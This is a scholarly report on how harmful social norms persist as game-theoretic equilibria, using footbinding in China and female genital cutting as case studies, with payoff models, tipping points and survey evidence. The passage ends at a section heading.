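# Harmful and inefficient social norms as stable equilibria

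## How a bad norm can be stable

A social norm is a rule of behavior that members of a group follow because they believe that others follow it and think they ought to. Norms govern how people queue, marry, divide food and answer insults. Many make life easier for everyone, but others lead people to injure children or kill over trivial matters, and some of these harmful norms have lasted for centuries. Economists, philosophers and anthropologists have tried to explain why such norms persist using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. On this account, a norm can survive even if it isn't good for the group and few people like it, as long as each person does best by following it while the others do.

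People carry on practices that many of them would gladly abolish. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) compared the Chinese custom of tightly binding young girls' feet to keep them small with infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting (removal of or injury to the external female genitals for non-medical reasons). He noted that people practice both customs even when they oppose them. A missionary in China reported in 1865 that some parents thought footbinding useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly.

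In the equilibrium account, a bad norm can be stable because no one gains by being the only person to stop following it. This explanation doesn't require the norm to do any hidden good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* gives the usual reasons for rejecting the idea that a durable custom must do such good: the purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it arose, and many norms are inefficient and widely unpopular. Whether competition eliminates such norms in the long run is a separate question.

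### Equilibria, conventions and norms

An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior from which no one gains by departing alone, given what the others do. A bad norm can meet this condition even when a different pattern would be better if the whole group adopted it.

A coordination game has at least two equilibria, and each person in it wants to match what others do. Driving is the standard everyday example. Where everyone keeps to the right, a driver who switches to the left will soon cause a collision, so keeping right is an equilibrium. Keeping left would also be an equilibrium.

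The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on such games in 1969. In this report, a convention is an equilibrium of a coordination game that people follow because they expect others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's own definition, which is stricter. It requires that everyone conform to some regularity and expect everyone else to. They must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each must prefer that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do, and they would have the same preference about some alternative regularity that is incompatible with the current one. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

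A convention can meet every condition in that list and still be worse than its alternative. It only has to leave people better off than if they failed to coordinate. They may not know that they could coordinate on anything else. Tyler Burge objected to Lewis on this point with the case of an isolated society whose members believe for religious reasons that theirs is the only possible language. Burge held that their language is still conventional. If he is right, people can also be stuck in a bad convention without ever having thought of another.

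Lewis's definition also helps to explain why people have moral feelings about conventions. A driver who keeps right wants every other driver to keep right too, so anyone who deviates is a nuisance to the rest. Lewis argued that people will therefore reproach or distrust deviators, and that conventions will tend to become norms. Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since rational agents could follow a convention without ever thinking that anyone ought to. Her point counts against Lewis's analysis of the concept, but not against his claim that conventions tend to become norms.

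The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines social norms proper in terms of expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it. Some members must also believe that those who expect them to follow the rule may sanction them, with a reward or with a penalty ranging from gossip to ostracism. People differ in how many others they count as "enough".

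The conditions for a norm do not require people to approve of it. Bicchieri discusses a woman who dislikes wearing a veil and does not think anyone has a duty to wear one. She will still wear it if she believes that many people think she ought to. If every woman around her is in the same position, they will all wear the veil even though they dislike it.

Bicchieri distinguishes conventions, which settle games that were coordination games from the start, from social norms, which apply where interests partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In her version of the dilemma, two people who both cooperate get 3 each and two who both defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Without a norm, defecting is the better choice whatever the other person does. If defecting against a cooperator brings reproach that feels as bad as losing 2, it yields only 2, while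 cooperating yields 3. Cooperation is then the best reply to cooperation, though defection is still the best reply to defection. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game with a good equilibrium and a bad one, and people's expectations of each other determine which one they reach.

### The marriage-matching game

The clearest worked example of a bad equilibrium is a model of female genital cutting. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues set out the model in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* to test it, and their own data from Sudan did not fit it. The model still shows how the mechanism is supposed to work, and development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programs that assume something like it.

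Each family has sons and daughters and follows one of two strategies. A cutting family cuts its daughters and demands cut wives for its sons. A non-cutting family leaves its daughters uncut and wants uncut wives for its sons. Cutting lowers the family's payoff by *c*, which covers the girl's pain and trauma, the medical expenses, and the risks of infection, infertility and death. Families meet at random to arrange marriages. A successful marriage raises the family's payoff by *b*, which is greater than *c*, and a match succeeds only if both families follow the same strategy.

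Let *p* be the share of families that cut. A cutting family pays *c* for certain and meets another cutting family with probability *p*, so it can expect *pb* − *c*. A non-cutting family pays nothing and finds a partner with probability 1 − *p*, so it can expect (1 − *p*)*b*. The two strategies do equally well when

*pb* − *c* = (1 − *p*)*b*, that is, when *p* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2 the threshold is 12/20, or 0.6.

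| Share of families that cut | Expected payoff if a family cuts | Expected payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 |
| 0% | −2 | 10 |

Each family gets a payoff of 8 if all families cut their daughters and 10 if none do. Every family would be better off if none cut, but no family can bring that about alone. A family that stops while the rest continue spares its daughters, but its payoff falls from 8 to 0 because its children find no one to marry.

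The 60% point is also an equilibrium, because no family gains by switching, but it is unstable. If slightly more than 60% of families cut, the others do better by cutting too and the share rises to 100%, while if slightly fewer do, the share falls to zero. The threshold is therefore a tipping point, the share of people following a practice beyond which the rest do better by joining them. To end universal cutting, about 40% of families have to stop together. Past that mark, the remaining families do better by stopping too, so no one needs to persuade them.

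The families who go first take a risk, though. At the tipping point everyone gets 4, less than in either settled state. A family that joins the 40% gives up half its former payoff in the hope that the others will move quickly. A promise to stop does little for it unless it can see enough other families making the same promise.

The share of families that has to stop together, (*b* − *c*)/(2*b*), falls as the perceived cost rises. If families come to believe that the cost is 4 rather than 2, the share drops from 40% to 30%. At a cost of 8 it is 10%. In this model, more damaging practices are therefore easier to end, and a practice cannot survive if its cost exceeds the value of a marriage, because a family would then rather forgo marriage than cut, even if no other family stopped. Below that limit, a family that learns the true cost still does worse by stopping alone. At a cost of 8, it gets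 2 by cutting and 0 by stopping.

### Punishment

In the marriage game, a family that stops cutting suffers because its children cannot find a match. Nobody punishes the family, and its neighbors need not wish it ill. Deliberate enforcement can also sustain a norm, and it works for a much wider range of norms because the behavior need not involve matching.

However, punishing people takes effort and invites retaliation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the problem this creates for cooperation. People who punish defectors supply a public good, since the resulting better behavior benefits everyone in the group, including those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. If these people do better than the punishers, punishment should die out, and cooperation with it. People could punish those who fail to punish, but then somebody has to punish those who fail to do that.

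Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, ended this regress with a strategy they called moralistic. A moralist obeys the rule, punishes anyone who breaks it, and also punishes anyone who fails to punish when they should. Failing to punish counts as another way of breaking the rule, so no further layer of punishment is needed. If punishment is severe enough, a population of moralists is stable.

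"Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" shows that punishment can stabilize even a rule that benefits no one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying such a rule takes 2 points from each person and helping to punish takes 1. In a group of moralists, who punish both violators and people who fail to punish, a lone offender of either kind loses 8 points. Breaking the rule saves 2 points and loses 8, while obeying but refusing to punish saves 1 and loses 8. Everyone therefore does better by obeying and punishing, even though the rule leaves each of them 2 points worse off. These comparisons don't depend on the rule's value to the group, so the punishment that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain a pointless or cruel rule just as well.

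Enforcement of this kind is also easy to sustain. When almost everyone obeys, moralists have almost no one to punish, so they rarely lose the 1 unit of payoff that punishing takes. An outsider might see no punishment and conclude that people obey freely.

The model explains how such a norm persists but not how it starts, because a single moralist in a population that ignores the rule would have to punish everybody, which would be ruinous. It is also unclear whether people really behave like moralists. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data in which people punish noncooperators even in one-shot encounters, where they have nothing to gain by it later. This is good evidence that people punish violators, but weaker evidence that they also punish bystanders who don't punish violators, as the moralistic strategy requires.

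The caste custom itself penalizes bystanders who don't enforce it. In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, George Akerlof (1976) asked how a caste system could survive in an economy of people pursuing their own profit. He compared this with the textbook model of perfect competition (introduction, 2009 reprint), whose equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In that model, a caste rule about jobs should collapse, because an employer could undercut competitors by hiring capable workers from the wrong caste who will do skilled work for less.

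In Akerlof's model of a caste code, self-interest is enough to make people comply, even if they don't believe in caste. The code assigns occupations by caste and makes an outcaste of anyone who breaks it or deals with someone who has. An employer who hires across caste lines may well make his goods more cheaply, but customers avoid them because other customers would shun any buyer. The rule lasts because each person expects the others to enforce it. As in the marriage game, people can escape only in large numbers. Here, the rule-breakers would need a group large enough to work for, buy from and sell to one another without relying on anyone else.

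It is harder to say how much of actual caste behavior this explains. *Those who can't sort, steal*, a later study of caste and rent-seeking in rural India, cites Akerlof's analysis alongside a finding by Hnatkovska and colleagues that only 41% of their Indian sample in 2004–05 worked in a different occupation from the head of their household. A caste equilibrium would produce low mobility, but so would parents simply passing skills, land and contacts to their children, so the figure is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

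### What random deviation does over long periods

Real people make mistakes, try things out and act on conviction, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that they always choose what benefits them most. If enough people happen to deviate at the same time, the group can cross a tipping point, and given long enough this is bound to happen. Neither bad nor good equilibria therefore last forever, and the question becomes which equilibrium a group spends most of its time in.

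H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) model populations in which people nearly always choose the best reply to what others have been doing, but with a small probability do something else. As that probability shrinks toward zero, the population spends almost all of its time in particular equilibria, which theorists call stochastically stable. In a coordination game with two practices, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more simultaneous deviations to leave, even if people would be better off with the other.

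Suppose an old practice is worth 3 to each person who follows it, whatever others do, while a new one is worth 4 if the person they deal with has also adopted it and 0 if not. This has the same structure as the stag hunt, Rousseau's parable in which hunters can each catch a hare alone but need everyone's help to catch a stag. If a share *q* of people has adopted the new practice, it is worth 4*q* on average, which is more than 3 only when *q* is above 75%. Everyone would be better off if the whole group switched, but the group will leave the old practice only if more than three quarters of its members switch at once, and even then it will slide back if more than a quarter later return to the old practice.

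Even in a small group, random deviations strongly favor the worse practice. Suppose twenty people each deviate, independently, in one round out of ten. At least sixteen must deviate together to move the group to the new practice, which has about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of happening in any given round. At least six must deviate to bring the group back, which has about a 1 in 90 chance. The worse practice has this advantage because it is safe, in that someone who sticks with it always gets something.

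In the marriage game, noise favors the better practice. More than 40% of families must deviate to leave universal cutting, compared with more than 60% to leave universal non-cutting. The cutting equilibrium is easier to leave whatever numbers are chosen, because *c* is above zero and the threshold (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*) is therefore always above one half.

The mathematics describes where a population eventually ends up, but getting there may take too long to help anyone alive. With twenty families and the same one-in-ten rate of deviation, the chance that enough of them stop together is about 1 in 17,000 per round. If a round is a year, the average wait is longer than recorded history. With two hundred families, the chance falls below 1 in 10²⁸.

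Noise can also favor norms that rest on punishment. In the earlier example, following the useless rule costs 2. Suppose the penalty for violating it grows with the share of people who enforce it, up to 8, and the cost of enforcing it grows with the share who violate it, up to 1. Enforcers then do better than violators once they make up more than a third of the group. To end the rule, more than two thirds have to abandon it together, and a harsher penalty would raise that share.

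The calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that deviations are equally likely under either practice and that everyone deals with everyone. If people take more care to avoid deviating when it would ruin a daughter's prospects, the bad equilibrium will last longer than the calculation implies. If people deal mostly with a few neighbors, a handful of deviators can pass the tipping point among themselves and spread the change from there, so the norm may change far sooner. The sizes of these effects vary, so the models are better at showing which practice random deviations favor than at predicting when a norm will change.

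### Inefficient norms and harmful norms

So far, "bad" has meant both inefficient and harmful. A norm is inefficient if an available alternative would leave everyone concerned better off. It is harmful if it seriously damages some people, whether or not others gain. A tedious round of gift-giving that every household would happily drop is inefficient but does little harm. Cutting, as modeled in the marriage game, is both, because it injures girls and every family would gain if all of them stopped. A norm can also be harmful without being inefficient, when someone benefits from it.

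The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game that shows how this happens. Two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at the first restaurant gives one of them 2 and the other 1, meeting at the second gives the reverse, and failing to meet gives both nothing. If they have settled on the first restaurant, the arrangement is unfair but efficient, because any change would leave the favored diner worse off. Even tossing a coin each time, which gives both an average of 1.5, would lower that diner's average by half a point. The same logic applies when the right to hold skilled jobs takes the place of dinner and a high caste takes the place of the favored diner, but the unfairness is then serious. Lewis's definition of convention fits such cases badly because it requires everyone to have roughly the same preferences.

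Whether everyone would be better off without a custom depends on whose interests one counts. The marriage game treats a family as a single player with a single payoff, although the girl bears the injury and her parents make the choice. It also assumes that nobody values cutting for its own sake. Efferson and colleagues mention that in some societies men may have enough power in the marriage market to demand costly signals of fidelity. If so, some men gain from the custom, and ending it would not benefit everyone. The comparison between payoffs of 8 and 10 also compares two settled states and leaves out the transition. A family whose daughters are already cut would be worse off if other families suddenly began to prefer uncut wives for their sons, so it might resist a reform that it would have welcomed ten years earlier.

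How a norm can end depends on whether anyone profits from it. If the norm is merely inefficient, no one does, and people mainly need assurance that enough others will change with them. If some people profit, they will refuse to join an agreement to stop, and they may have the motive and the means to punish those who join. An agreement among the victims may still be enough if there are enough of them to manage without the people who profit. Otherwise someone has to buy off, outvote or overpower those people.

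A norm can also change from one type to the other. Mackie argues that footbinding and infibulation both began as ways for very powerful men to secure exclusive sexual access to their many wives and concubines, and that both outlived the conditions that produced them. If he is right, the customs at first served these men, but long afterwards ordinary families kept them up because other ordinary families did.

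## Footbinding in China

Footbinding lasted for about a thousand years and then, in any one place, usually disappeared within a generation. Mackie took this sudden end as a sign that the custom was a convention. Anthropologists and economists have since analyzed interviews with thousands of women who grew up while the custom was ending. Their evidence supports parts of his account and counts against others.

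### The practice and its spread

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel, and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night until it was bowed, pointed and about four inches long. The worst of the pain lasted six to ten years. Some girls developed ulcers, gangrene or paralysis. Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps 10% of girls died, but it comes from a general history of China rather than from a count. In interviews that Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) analyzed in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, 24% of 4,151 women with bound feet said their feet had become infected, a figure that leaves out anyone who died of an infection. *A Pilot Study on Gait Kinematics of Old Women with Bound Feet* notes that survivors had trouble walking, squatting and rising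 from a chair.

Some families used a lighter form that broke the toes but spared the arch, so a woman could later unbind her feet and walk more or less normally. Even so, girls often resisted binding. Of 3,302 women in Sichuan province who described their attitude to it, 44% said they had resisted and only 20% had agreed.

The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem in praise of a dancer in "the palace style". The custom passed from the palace to court circles, then to the wider upper class, and eventually to much of the population. It grew more extreme as it spread. Dancers supposedly started it, but feet became so small that dancing died out. Footbinding was normal by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), and by one estimate 50 to 80% of Chinese women had bound feet in 1835, depending on the district. The exceptions were mostly poor families who needed their women to work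 in the fields or workshops.

Governments tried to stop footbinding long before it ended. The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century, tried to abolish it in 1665 by threatening harsh penalties, but failed completely. An edict of 1847 also failed, and influential scholars condemned the custom throughout the nineteenth century without visible effect. If parents thought natural feet would ruin a daughter's marriage prospects, they would obey a ban only if they feared the penalty more or expected other families to obey too.

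### Why families kept it up

In Mackie's view, footbinding began in the palace, where an emperor might keep several thousand women and could not watch them all. Families in the rank just below wanted to place their daughters in the palace, so they copied the practice and competed to outdo one another. As these daughters moved up, sons in their rank ran short of brides, so families one rank further down bound their daughters' feet to fill the gap. This repeated at each rank down to the poorest that could afford footbinding. Feet kept getting smaller because a girl had to look more chaste than her rivals, not just meet a fixed standard.

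The evidence for this origin is weak. Mackie suggests only that slave traders may have bound girls to stop them running away, and that courtesans then adapted their dancing to the restraint. But his explanation of why footbinding lasted doesn't depend on this guess. He compares the custom to a theater audience in which the tallest people have taken the front row and then stand up. Everyone behind has to stand as well, and sees no better. If the tall people later leave, the rest stay standing, because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. An ordinary man with one wife had little need to hobble her and would have gained from a healthy wife who could work. Yet parents believed that men would refuse a bride with natural feet, and men believed that such a bride would be unfaithful.

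Mackie calls a belief of this kind a belief trap, one that people can't revise because they think testing it is too risky. He gives the example of the Bambara of Mali, who practice female genital cutting and believe that a man will die if his penis touches a clitoris during intercourse, so couples are unwilling to test the belief. Chinese parents who doubted that a daughter needed bound feet to marry could test that belief only by leaving her feet unbound and risking her future.

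A belief trap can keep families binding their daughters' feet even when there is no coordination problem. If men refuse to marry women with natural feet, parents are correct that their daughters need bound feet to marry, and no family can safely stop until others do. If men would accept such women, any family could stop without loss, but where everyone binds, there are no unbound daughters whose marriages could show this. Information helps much more in the second case, which the interviews partly support.

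### The Schelling diagram

Mackie borrowed a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain how such a custom could end quickly. It plots how well a family does by binding a daughter's feet, and by leaving them natural, against the share of other families who have made one of these choices.

Purely for illustration, let *q* be the share of other families who leave feet natural, and suppose the payoff is 4*q* from binding and −3 + 10*q* from natural feet. Both payoffs rise with *q*. Natural feet gain value as more families accept them, because a daughter then has more possible husbands. Binding also gains value, because Mackie treats it as a competitive advantage that is worth more when fewer girls have it. The payoff from natural feet starts lower but rises faster.

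When every family binds, *q* is 0. Each family gets 0, and one that stopped on its own would get −3. When no family binds, each gets 7, and one that started on its own would get 4. No family gains by switching alone in either case, so both are equilibria, and every family prefers the second.

Mackie marks two points between them. The first, *k*, is the size of the smallest group whose members would be better off if they all changed together, even if no one else followed. At *k*, the payoff from natural feet equals the payoff families got when everyone bound, which was 0, so −3 + 10*k* = 0 and *k* = 0.3. A group of exactly 30% breaks even, and a larger one gains. The second point, *t*, is the tipping point, where the two payoffs are equal, so 4*t* = −3 + 10*t* and *t* = 0.5.

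Suppose that reformers persuade 30% of families to pledge. These families no longer lose by pledging, but they are well short of the 50% needed to tip everyone else. The reformers then spend some years telling people what binding does to girls and how well women manage without it. Families come to value binding less and natural feet more. The payoff from binding is now −1 + 4*q*, and the payoff from natural feet is −2.5 + 10*q*. The lines cross where −1 + 4*t* = −2.5 + 10*t*, so *t* falls to 0.25.

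| Share of others with natural feet | Binding, before campaign | Natural, before campaign | Binding, after campaign | Natural, after campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −3 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 25% | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7.5 |

The 30% of families who have already pledged now exceed the tipping point, so other families do better by joining them, and the custom collapses. Without the pledges, the same campaign would have changed nobody's behavior, because a family acting alone would still get −2.5 by stopping and −1 by binding. Mackie therefore advised reformers to judge an education campaign by what people think, because their behavior may not change until families change together.

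Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears once the group reaches *k*, but on his own diagram it lasts until *t*. Before the campaign, with 30% pledged, a member who quietly binds her daughter's feet gets 1.2 instead of 0. Until the group reaches *t*, members need another reason to keep the pledge. Mackie does give one, since they pledged in public, at first within church congregations, and a family that broke its pledge lost honor.

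Much also depends on the assumption that binding benefits a family more when fewer families do it. In the marriage-matching game it benefits them less, which is why the first families to stop had to make a real sacrifice. In Mackie's version, a large enough group that stops binding gains immediately and has a strong incentive to recruit others.

### The campaign and the end of the custom

Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874 for their Chinese converts. They took the idea from the American temperance movement, whose members pledged to give up alcohol. Parents who joined promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Much of the pledge's effect came from the second promise, which meant that there would be husbands for the daughters. Western women founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895 to reach the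 non-Christian elite. In 1897 Chinese reformers set up an Anti-Footbinding Society that eventually had 300,000 members.

The societies also told people that no other country bound women's feet and that the world was laughing at China for it. On Mackie's account, this shamed people but also offered them a way out of the belief trap. After so many centuries of footbinding, they had no living example of the alternative until they heard about foreign women who walked, married and had children with natural feet.

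The 300,000 members were less than one in a thousand of China's roughly 400 million people. But *k* and *t* are shares of a local marriage market, so a few hundred families might be enough in one town. Mackie also points out that marriage markets overlap, so families in a town that has tipped may look for brides in the next one and help to tip that too. The national total doesn't show whether members were concentrated enough for this to happen.

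Mackie dates the end of footbinding in the cities to between 1895 and 1912. For the countryside, he cites figures that the sociologist Sidney Gamble published in 1943 for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing. In these figures, the share of females with bound feet falls from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. The figures must describe successive groups of girls rather than all women alive in each year, because most women with bound feet in 1899 were still alive twenty years later, and many could not have undone the damage. They therefore measure how fast parents stopped binding their daughters' feet, which is the right measure for a theory about parents' choices, but they come from a single area.

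Elsewhere the custom lasted much longer. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown et al., 2012) reported that in nine of eleven northern counties, more than 65% of girls born in 1925–29 had their feet bound at some point. For girls born in 1930–34, the rate was half or less in all but one. In Luliang, in the southwestern province of Yunnan, it stayed above 80% even for girls born in the early 1940s. Steep falls at different dates would be expected if separate marriage markets tipped one after another, but also if some other cause reached different counties at different times, as cheap factory cloth did.

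### Binding as a way to keep girls at work

Most Chinese families were poor farmers, so it is puzzling that they would cripple girls whose work they needed. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates (2017) draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue that binding was an effective way to make very young girls sit still and work with their hands. Girls spun thread, wove cloth and made mats and shoes, which their families used or sold. Then railways, dredged rivers and better roads brought factory yarn and cloth into country markets. In some markets, raw cotton came to cost more than homespun thread, so hand-spinning was worthless and families had less reason to keep girls sitting still by binding their feet.

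If this is right, footbinding in the countryside was not a convention, because parents who profited from keeping a daughter seated at work would have done so whatever their neighbors did. The custom would have been harmful without being inefficient from the parents' point of view, and a pledge would not have helped end it.

One woman's history shows how this might have worked. Ms. Wang, as Brown and colleagues call her, was born in Hubei in 1926. Her mother, the family's weaver, died when Wang was six or seven, and an uncle bound Wang's feet soon afterwards, when she was about eight. Her elder sister's feet had been bound at twelve. Wang became an outstanding spinner and weaver, and one grain bag she made bought enough rice to feed eight people for ten days. Her family kept her at home until she was twenty-four, about six years past the usual age for marriage, and then married her into a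 much poorer household. However, she married in 1950, just after the revolution, when relatives may have been wary of a match with a prosperous family.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested the labor explanation on a larger scale, with 4,973 women from ten counties in Sichuan and 2,710 from twenty counties in eleven other inland provinces. They controlled for county, year of birth, family wealth, education and, outside Sichuan, whether the mother had bound feet. Girls who did handwork commercially, for sale, wages or barter, were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had bound feet in the eleven provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Both effects were statistically significant, but the one for the eleven provinces narrowly lost significance when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data as a check. Having a mother with bound feet was a stronger predictor than commercial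 handwork.

Two other results do not fit well with the idea that parents bound girls' feet to make them productive. Among the 137 spinners with complete records, those with bound feet produced no more thread per day than the others, though binding seemed to raise output in one county. Girls' feet were also bound from about age five, while the typical spinner in this group learned to spin at about eleven. Parents may have been planning ahead, or may have wanted girls to do simpler tasks while they were small. Families may also have bound their daughters' feet for other reasons and then given them work they could do sitting down, which would produce the same correlation.

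Gates had shown Mackie some of her early results before his article went to press. Her respondents almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding, and she concluded that the societies had done little except perhaps among urban people and the elite. Mackie replied that her findings complemented his. He saw signs in her work that the societies and the example of the elite had influenced villagers indirectly. He said that his account already allowed for families weighing a better marriage against the need for heavy labor, and that her respondents confirmed that families openly discussed that choice. He also stressed that footbinding vanished for good, while other customs governing women changed unevenly. Indirect influence is hard to test, and the permanent end of footbinding does little to distinguish the two theories, because the market for homespun thread never recovered either.

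### Did bound feet help a girl to marry?

Mackie's account depends on the marriage market, so Brown and colleagues looked for effects of footbinding there. They used interviews with 7,314 rural women and compared the wealth of each woman's family before and after marriage, scoring two points for land and one each for a house and a draft animal. To study a time when binding was still the norm, they kept only five-year birth cohorts in which at least half the women had ever had bound feet.

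About 31% of the women married into a wealthier household and 22% into a poorer one. Women whose feet were still bound at marriage were more likely to marry into a wealthier household only in Sichuan. Binding made no reliable difference in the northern, central and southwestern counties. Of the women interviewed, 99% had married, and only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet, although many women had grown up hearing that no one would marry a girl with big feet.

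This is strong evidence that, by then, parents who thought binding necessary for marriage were mistaken, but weaker evidence about what had sustained the custom in earlier centuries. Outside the central counties, about 70% of women who married by 1949 had once had bound feet, but only about 35% of these still had them at marriage, so roughly three brides in four had natural or let-out feet. On Mackie's diagram, such a market has already tipped, and binding should bring no advantage. Where nearly everyone binds, bound women can't all marry up either, but a penalty for the few who refuse is enough to sustain the custom.

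That penalty should be easiest to find among the earliest marriages, for which only Sichuan has data. Most women who married there between 1907 and 1924 had bound feet, but the minority who did not were less likely to marry down than unbound women who married later, when unbound feet were much more common. Mackie's account implies the reverse. This doesn't refute him, because the wealth measure is crude and a family could lose standing without losing wealth. But it does suggest that, at least toward the end, families were trapped more by a false belief about their daughters' marriage prospects than by a real shortage of willing husbands. There were an estimated 15 to 20% more marriageable men than women, so most men could not be very selective.

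The economists Fan and Wu (2023) try to combine the two motives in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*. Under the Song dynasty, the civil service examinations became the main route to high office, and a man's rank, which had depended largely on his family, came to depend more on his own results. In their account, this widened the gap between a very good marriage and a poor one, so women competed harder for the best men, and footbinding was one way to compete. Families had to weigh this advantage against the work a daughter with bound feet could not do. The model implies that binding should be more common where men had better chances of rising through the examinations, and less common where women's labor was more valuable. Fan and Wu found both patterns in archival data.

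Fan and Wu's account explains better than Mackie's why the poorest families so often left their daughters' feet unbound. They agree with Bossen and Gates that labor mattered, but they see binding as a burden on families that needed workers, while Bossen and Gates see it as a way to get work done. Both could be true, since a girl with bound feet was a poor field hand but could spin as well as anyone.

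### How much of the decline each cause explains

No one has measured the separate contributions, but the labor figures allow a rough estimate. If 70% of girls in commercial handwork had bound feet and that work disappeared, the share would fall to about 56% at a ratio of 1.24, and only to about 67% at Sichuan's 1.05. Actual rates fell almost to zero. The estimate leaves out handwork for the family's own use, and comparing individual girls can miss changes that affect a whole county. Even so, the measured difference is much too small to explain the decline by itself.

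Lost earnings could have mattered more if Mackie was right about tipping. In the illustrative example, suppose that they make binding worth 1.5 less to every family. The tipping point then falls from 50% to 25%, as it did after the campaign. If 30% of families already leave feet natural because they need field hands, the rest will follow without pledges. If the loss exceeds 3, families will stop binding even if everyone else continues. Tipping would explain how footbinding could collapse almost completely when the differences between girls were small, but the interviews can't confirm it. The parents who had made the decisions had died before the researchers arrived, so nobody could ask them what they had expected other families to do.

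The case that pledge societies ended footbinding is strongest in the coastal cities, where the societies were active and the custom ended first. Mackie points out that modernization in general fits the timing less well. Parents still arranged 54% of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938, long after city families had begun to give up binding. But there are no surveys from those cities, and textile mills, another possible cause of the decline, were opening there during the same years. In the inland countryside, there is almost no evidence that the societies reached families directly.

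Fan and Wu's model explains the rise of the custom better than its end. In an earlier draft quoted in *Some economics of foot binding* (2019), they attributed the decline partly to the abolition of the examinations in 1905 and the new opportunities girls gained afterwards, and partly to the modern textile industry, which gave families more to lose by keeping women from other work. The examinations ended everywhere at once, so their abolition can't explain why parents in Tinghsien gave up binding decades before parents in Luliang, but local differences in work could.

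The effect of government bans is harder to judge. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have had bound feet as women who hadn't. Many recalled unbinding their feet to avoid a fine and rebinding them once the inspectors had left. But comparing individuals would miss the effect of a ban that changed what a whole village expected, because girls who hadn't heard of the ban would have benefited as much as those who had.

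In Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, a ban seems to have worked. The share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. Unlike the Tinghsien figures, these cover women who were already adults, so a great many must have unbound their feet. Brown (2016), in *Footbinding, Industrialization, and Evolutionary Explanation*, credits effective enforcement by the colonial administration, which the governments of republican China never managed. Elliott Fan and colleagues also found that more women unbound their feet in townships that grew sugarcane, a crop that gave women a reason to work on their feet. They tested whether cane was the cause by using the routes of railways built only to carry it, and the effect held. They also found some support for the idea that families had bound their daughters' feet to compete for husbands.

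## Why female genital cutting persists

Unlike footbinding, female genital cutting continues, so researchers can ask parents why they have their daughters cut and count how many girls in a village have been cut. Researchers have therefore tested Mackie's convention account much more rigorously on cutting than on footbinding.

More than 230 million girls and women alive today have undergone cutting, and about 4.5 million more girls are at risk in 2026, according to UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), a joint statement by the heads of six UN bodies. Global Issues' *Over 230 million women and girls subjected to female genital mutilation* (2024) reports that the total rose by 30 million between 2016 and 2024. PTV News' *More than 230-M female genital mutilation survivors worldwide* attributes most of the rise to population growth and gives regional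 totals of 144 million in Africa, 80 million in Asia and 6 million in the Middle East.

Rates vary widely between countries and are falling in many of them. In Somalia 99% of women aged 15 to 49 have undergone cutting, and in Guinea 95%. In Sierra Leone the rate among girls aged 15 to 19 fell from 95% to 61% in thirty years. According to the UN statement, nearly two-thirds of people in countries where cutting is prevalent want it to end. That doesn't by itself show that families are trapped, because they may mostly be people who have already stopped or never started.

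The World Health Organization divides cutting into four types: removal of part or all of the clitoris, removal of the labia as well, infibulation, and other injuries such as pricking. Infibulation narrows the vaginal opening, often by stitching. Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that, in six African countries, a single year's cohort of 15-year-old girls will lose nearly 130,000 years of life because cutting causes complications in pregnancy and childbirth.

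### What the convention account predicts

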